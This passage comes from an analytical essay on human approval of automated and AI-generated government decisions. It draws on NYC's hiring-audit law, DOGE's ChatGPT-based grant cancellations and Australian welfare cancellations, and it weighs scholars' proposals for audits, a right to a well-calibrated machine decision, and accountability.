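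Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the audits that reported the number of missing applicants, and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could fall below 0.8. They accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure was 28 per cent, which is still high enough to make a published passing result unreliable.

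A regulator who reads only the report may not be able to resolve such doubts. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) points out that regulators and procurement reviewers work from the audit report, not the code behind it. Local Law 144 at least requires the report to give the number of people whose category is unknown.

### When the State Comptroller checked the city

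The test calls to the 311 helpline were part of an audit that the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025 and found DCWP's enforcement of Local Law 144 ineffective.

DCWP reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits again and found at least 17 potential violations, which suggests that DCWP had missed nearly all of them. Some of the 17 may turn out to be harmless, but if all were real, DCWP caught about 6 per cent of them. DCWP had a formal workbook for such reviews and access to technical experts elsewhere in the city government, but used neither for these decisions.

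Both reviews started from lists that Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of companies that had published audits. Re-examining those 32 companies could not reveal employers that should have published an audit but had not.

DCWP replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. Timko and Schmidt report that it accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. They work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and so stands to gain from stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper reports the same number of violations. DCWP refused to study why so few people complained or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. That refusal is hard to defend, because few applicants can tell whether a tool falls under the law, and most of the test calls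 were misrouted.

The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and more staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) describes plans for 71 more posts and a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. In October 2026 DCWP also proposed a rule that would stop companies from escaping liability under the city's consumer protection laws by blaming technology. But an employer who wants to avoid Local Law 144 claims instead that a person made the decision, and the proposed rule would not help to disprove that.

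### Should courts trust an agency's audit?

Caputo proposes that each US federal agency keep a dossier on every AI system it uses in its decisions, recording the system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. A court would then defer to an agency that had audited its AI against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. If a new version of a model in effect changed the rule it applied, the agency would have to go through a new procedure.

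This approach is attractive because an agency can often reuse one evaluation across thousands of decisions, so the cost of oversight would grow more slowly than the number of cases. This would recover some of the savings that Citron expected from correcting software once for everybody.

New York's record shows how such deference could go wrong. An agency might receive it for an audit that used invented data or covered other organisations' cases, and judges who saw only the report would have trouble noticing. The standards would also have to cover the officials who approve the output. If a benefits agency defends a refusal on the grounds that an officer checked the generated summary, the judge needs to know how many planted omissions that agency's officers caught when tested on files like the claimant's, with the same version of the model that wrote her summary.

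## What the cases share and where scholars disagree about them

This table asks the same four questions of each documented case.

| Case | Who wrote the text | Who approved it | Who could have stopped it | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado benefits | Software applying rules that state employees had coded | A county eligibility worker | The worker, by entering false data; a hearing officer, on appeal | Very little, because the system kept no audit trail |
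| Arkansas home care | An algorithm that set care hours | The state's human services department | Nobody at the agency knew how to check a result | One woman's case, which the algorithm's author worked out by hand at trial |
| Australian tax letter (*Pintarich*) | Tax office software | Nobody, according to the court | Unclear | The letter, which looked like a decision |
| European credit scores | The credit agencies' software | A lender or phone company | The same company, though banks almost always followed a bad score | The score, but not how the agency had calculated it |
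| British asylum summaries | GPT-4o | The caseworker deciding the claim | The caseworker, by reading the transcript | The transcript, but claimants do not receive the summary |
| Moroccan asylum refusal | Unknown; a judge suspected AI | A Home Office official | The official or the first appeal judge | A reference to a policy note that nobody could find |
| Kémy Adé's refusal | Possibly generative AI, which the department used on her file | An immigration officer | The officer, by comparing the duties with her application | The false duties, but not where they came from |
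| US humanities grants | ChatGPT, answering Fox's question | McDonald in name, Fox and Cavanaugh in fact | Fox and Cavanaugh, who overruled McDonald | Emails and spreadsheets, after a lawsuit |
| US transport rules | Gemini, under the department's plans | The Secretary of Transportation | Department lawyers, the White House or a court | The published reasons, but not the prompts |
| Kazakh fund's board | SKAI, for its own opinions | The directors, by vote | The human directors | Votes, but not who signs SKAI's ballots |
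| Australian benefit cancellations | Software | An officer rejected the excuse, but nobody chose to cancel | Officials who could pause the software | The statute, compared with what officers did |
| Deloitte's review | Deloitte staff, partly with AI | Deloitte, then the department that published it | A reviewer at either organisation | The footnotes |

### Control, sources and records

The officials involved did not always control the result. McDonald's name went on the letters cancelling humanities grants after two visitors from DOGE had overruled him. Australian welfare officers decided whether a job seeker had a reasonable excuse, and software turned their answer into a cancellation. More careful reading would not have helped in either case, because McDonald had already objected and the officers had considered the excuses.

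Reviewers need the source to catch an error, but having it does not guarantee that they will. Some reviewers lacked it. German banks could not see how SCHUFA had calculated a score, and the first judge in the Moroccan woman's appeal relied on a note that nobody could later find. But the officer who refused Adé could have opened her application, and Home Office caseworkers have the interview transcript.

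Sometimes a record existed, but the people affected had trouble getting it. DOGE's spreadsheets showed what ChatGPT had written about each grant, but grantees saw them only after months of litigation. Colorado's claimants could not have obtained an audit trail even by suing, because the system never made one.

Most of the people who exposed these faults had no part in approving the text. Adé knew the job duties were not hers. An academic recognised that Deloitte had cited a book his colleague never wrote. Outside lawyers noticed the unlawful Australian cancellations while advising on something else, and the Ombudsman later established how many people the cancellations had affected. All of them could compare the text or the software's behaviour with something independent, which fits the experiments on human reviewers. Colorado's workers and McDonald also noticed faults, but they lacked the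 power to fix the cause.

These cases probably make approval look worse than it is, because errors that a caseworker corrects quickly rarely reach a court or a newspaper. The cases are therefore better evidence of how approval fails than of how often it fails.

### The case for more automation

In *Regulating by Robot*, Coglianese and Lehr (2017) argue that American agencies could, under existing law, automate many decisions about individuals and even the choice between possible regulations. They mean machine learning that predicts an outcome, such as whether a pipeline will fail. Officials give the algorithm an objective function, a mathematical statement of the goal, and the algorithm finds the option that best meets it.

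Coglianese and Lehr argue that using an algorithm is closer to taking a measurement than to handing over power. A food safety official who uses a thermometer to decide how to store fish has not delegated the decision to the thermometer. Officials can also reject the algorithm's choice or switch it off, and Coglianese and Lehr think humans keep "ultimate control" as long as an official must sign each rule.

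Coglianese and Lehr expect algorithms to do well under the *Mathews* test, partly because an agency can measure an algorithm's error rate before using it. In *Mathews*, the Supreme Court accepted a process in which appeals reversed 3.3 per cent of decisions, and a later court accepted 4.4 per cent. Courts have called rates around 50 per cent a substantial risk. Judges have disagreed about rates in between. One court thought 18.96 per cent slight, while a dissenting justice thought 11.67 per cent high. Coglianese and Lehr think courts would probably accept an algorithm with an error rate below 5 per cent.

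Coglianese and Lehr concede that reversal rates miss people who never appeal, and that *Goldberg* may still prevent agencies from automating decisions to end welfare payments. They also concede that few claimants could question an algorithm themselves, so they suggest independent statistical experts or a public rulemaking before the agency starts using it.

In *Law and Empathy in the Automated State*, Coglianese (2023) argues that software could be more accountable than officials, because thousands of employees may shirk or pursue their own interests, while software follows the objectives its designers set. But he worries that an automated government would lack empathy, and wants people to still be able to speak to a human who acknowledges their situation.

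Other scholars doubt that automated decisions can meet legal standards so easily. Waldman's *Power, Process, and Automated Decision-Making* (2019) argues that automated decisions are as prone to bias and mistakes as human ones, and so hard to question that they undermine due process. Bell's *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?* (2021) accepts that AI could make low-level decisions more consistent, but argues that its opacity threatens the values of administrative law. Solove and Matsumi (2024) object that automation changes the decision itself by favouring facts that can be quantified. Language models weaken that objection because they can read an applicant's own account.

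The thermometer comparison is also weaker for a language model. An agency can test a thermometer against a known temperature, but it has no such standard for what a memo should emphasize. The agency can count factual errors, as the Home Office did in its pilot, but that count is not directly comparable with the reversal rate in *Mathews*, because a faulty summary does not always lead to a wrong decision.

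The humanities cancellations would not meet even Coglianese and Lehr's standard, because nobody tested whether ChatGPT could identify DEI. Their argument therefore does not support an official who types a vague question into a chatbot and adopts the answer.

### Huq's right to a well-calibrated machine

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq considers four arguments for giving people a right to a decision by a person, as Article 22 of the GDPR partly does: that human decisions are more accurate overall, that people have an interest in taking part and giving their reasons, that the state must reason about people as individuals, and that automation harms society more widely. He finds that none supports a general right.

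The most difficult example for Huq is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was denied housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. A conscientious official investigated and found the mistake. Huq replies that one such rescue is little evidence of the total number of errors. When the US Supreme Court made federal sentencing guidelines non-binding in 2005, differences between judges' sentences rose sharply. Studies of probation officers also found that the officers' overrides made risk predictions less accurate.

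Limiting human review to people who appeal does not solve the problem, because people with money or education may be more likely to appeal whether or not they are right. Suppose software refuses benefits to 1,000 people, 50 of them wrongly. Twenty of the 50 appeal, as do 200 of the other 950. A reviewer who decides 90 per cent of appeals correctly fixes 18 errors and creates 20 new ones, leaving 52 errors instead of the original 50. A reviewer who decides 95 per cent correctly fixes 19 and creates ten, leaving 41.

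This way of counting gives both kinds of mistake the same weight, whereas *Goldberg* treated wrongly cutting someone off as worse. Huq points out that paying someone ineligible can take money from someone in need. This argument is convincing for a grant programme with a fixed budget, but less so for a benefit the state owes everyone who qualifies.

Huq proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, which courts could enforce, instead of a right to a human decision. At a minimum, the tool should not rely on flawed training data and should meet the industry's usual performance standards. It should also respect due process, privacy and equality. In a short Psyche essay, *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, Huq adds that reviewers should examine the tool's overall performance as well as individual cases.

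Huq would keep machines away from moral judgments and from decisions where what matters has no measurable proxy. People would therefore have to decide whether a documentary about the Holocaust deserved a grant. That limit was easier to maintain in 2020, when few agencies had software that could write a persuasive paragraph about a film's merits.

In *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, Coglianese reviews Huq's article and suggests that the public may eventually call for AI to make decisions.

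### The person nearest the failure

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish warns that the human closest to an automated system can be blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. She calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Here a person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

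*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from computer science. It classifies how arrangements with a human reviewer fail and finds that many failures are outside the reviewer's control. It argues that the law should consider how each arrangement works and avoid making scapegoats of the people in it.

The Home Office's rule that caseworkers must read all the evidence could have this effect. If a caseworker misses something that a summary left out, the rule puts her at fault, even if managers gave her too many cases to read every transcript. But Elish's warning does not excuse every reviewer. The officer could easily have found the mistake in Adé's refusal, unless the caseload left no time to open her file.

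Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, think lawmakers often add a person without deciding what that person is for. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers see a weakness in the software and add a human to make up for it, but forget that the combination creates its own problems. Organisations also add people to escape regulation, as an employer can under New York City's hiring law.

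They describe nine roles a person might have:

- correcting errors, bias or a poor fit with unusual circumstances
- keeping the system safe when something breaks
- giving reasons that make a decision more legitimate
- protecting the dignity of the person affected
- taking responsibility
- standing in for human values
- slowing the process down
- preserving a job
- helping people use the system

The roles need different arrangements. Someone who corrects errors needs time and the source documents, while someone who protects applicants' dignity may need to meet them. In Adé's case, Canada's immigration department said that an officer had verified the AI's content. That is error correction, so the department ought to be able to show how many errors its officers catch. If it mainly wants someone to take responsibility, it should say so. Elish's question is then whether the officer had enough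 control to deserve that responsibility.

Crootof and colleagues disagree among themselves about how far to trust AI, so their advice does not depend on optimism or pessimism about it. They want the law to regulate the person and the software as one system, and point to railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as fields where this has worked.

### Could AI make the state easier to scrutinise?

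Caputo argues that modern government was hard to understand long before language models. Agencies need experts to deal with complicated problems, but judges and citizens cannot easily follow what experts do. Courts therefore check whether agencies followed the right procedures, and those procedures become a burden. The US Environmental Protection Agency recently took three years to change one number in an air quality standard, a process that involved 700,000 comments and a 200-page explanation.

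Caputo uses "scrutability" to mean how easily outsiders can understand a decision and identify who is responsible for it. AI could make decisions easier to understand by letting a congressional aide ask which assumptions lie behind a cost estimate, or by explaining a proposed rule to the people it affects. Caputo sees the most promise in routine decisions that apply fixed criteria, such as many benefits claims. On contested questions of value, AI should only set out the options, because officials might otherwise pass off a political choice as a technical result.

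Caputo's proposal that agencies keep dossiers is the most hopeful of the proposals, and it includes a test for failure. Caputo predicts that the cost of auditing AI will grow more slowly than the complexity of the systems. If the cost grows as fast as the complexity, the dossiers will only add paperwork.

AI can help outsiders only with records they have. The record the government first produced on the humanities grants did not mention ChatGPT, so no model could have found ChatGPT's role from it. Caputo's dossiers would help, since they would state what the AI does, whether people review its output and whether they use their discretion in practice. But officials could still paste grant descriptions into a chatbot that no dossier covers.

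### Does approving each case protect anyone?

Green and Huq doubt that a person approving individual outputs will catch enough errors, and both would rather test the whole system. To enforce this, Green wants the public or an elected body to approve a system before use, while Huq relies on regulation and a right that people can enforce in court. Citron, who argues from due process, has more confidence in individual hearings, provided that officers receive a usable record and explain their reliance on the software.

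Australia's unlawful cancellations are strong evidence that involving a human may protect nobody, because an officer had considered every case. Adé's refusal is weaker evidence because it is a single failure. The humanities case shows clearly that a reviewer needs power as well as judgment, but it doesn't show how often reviewers notice mistakes.

The best evidence for human involvement comes from the same Australian system. After speaking to the job seekers, officers rejected more than a quarter of the alleged failures they investigated, though they may have been wrong in some cases. The job seekers did not have to appeal first, which avoids much of the problem Huq raises. Better software could not have found an illness that a job seeker had never mentioned, because no database contained it. This limits what an agency could achieve by improving its data, which Huq would recommend instead.

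This supports talking with the affected person before a decision more than it supports adding another signature. It also fits Coglianese's wish for an official who listens.

### Can generated reasons count as reasons?

Coglianese thinks an agency can usually meet its legal duty to give reasons by describing what an algorithm is for and showing that it works at least as well as the existing process. In *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*, Coglianese and Lehr (2018) similarly think it can be enough to explain an algorithm's purpose, design and basic functioning. An applicant might then not learn why she was refused, even though a court would learn why the agency trusts the tool.

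Huq adds that officials often act without giving reasons, and that designers build reasons into an algorithm when they choose its goal and data. The second point applies better to a carefully designed prediction tool than to Fox's one-line question. Dooling is much stricter and would have officials write the reasons themselves.

Caputo's position is between these. A model could replace a standard refusal with a letter explaining which medical evidence fell short, what work the claimant could still do and what she would need to prove on appeal. Caputo acknowledges that the model may invent a rationale, and wants agencies to check its citations against the file and test its claims on similar cases. But Caputo wants courts to rely on audits of the system, because an agency can always produce a convincing explanation for a particular output.

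Services Australia's template letters were as uninformative as the standard refusals that Caputo wants to replace. Adé's letter was wrong, but she could challenge it because it was specific. A generated reason can therefore help someone contest a decision even if it is poor evidence of what the official thought. It can't help if the agency withholds it, as DOGE did with ChatGPT's rationales.

No court in these cases has decided whether unchecked generated text satisfies a duty to give reasons. The European ruling on Dun & Bradstreet comes closest, because it requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", but it concerned a credit assessment. The majority in *Pintarich* required a mental process behind a decision, which fits Dooling's view, but the dispute was about whether a decision had been made. The humanities ruling offers even less guidance, because the judge did not decide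 the claim that most directly concerned the quality of the reasons.

### Who is responsible?

Fourie and colleagues would name a person for each decision, whereas Caputo's dossier would list the people responsible for the system, including those who can authorise changes to it. Caputo's approach seems fairer to a caseworker who did not choose the model or write its instructions, although she remains responsible for errors she had a realistic chance to catch.

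Coglianese and Lehr hold the agency responsible for policy, following a court that said this responsibility must not pass to a computer. The humanities ruling supports this, since the judge treated ChatGPT as the government's chosen instrument. But the ruling counts against Coglianese and Lehr's view that an official's signature preserves human control, because McDonald's signature did not show who had made the decision. The ruling is strong evidence on both points, though the government has appealed.

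The humanities grants case also complicates the idea that more presidential control makes responsibility clearer. Caputo reads *Trump v. Slaughter*, the June 2026 Supreme Court decision that let presidents remove the heads of independent agencies, as partly an attempt to make it obvious whom to blame. But the people who chose the humanities grants already worked for the president's own office, and grantees still had to sue to find out who they were.

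Suppliers' responsibility is harder to determine. The SCHUFA judgment made a credit agency answerable for its score, but the reasoning depends on Article 22 and on how closely banks followed the score. Deloitte repaid part of its fee, while the department remained responsible for the welfare system. The repayment was a settlement between a customer and a contractor, so it sets no rule about what either owes the people affected.

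Coglianese and Lehr would let a contractor keep some of its methods secret if the agency disclosed the goal. Caputo would require contracts that give agencies the right to audit a system and switch suppliers, and would not let a system decide people's rights if nobody could evaluate it. Caputo's rule is better suited to a case like Arkansas, where nobody at the agency could check a result.

None of these cases tested whether the developer of a language model, such as OpenAI, should answer for what the model writes.
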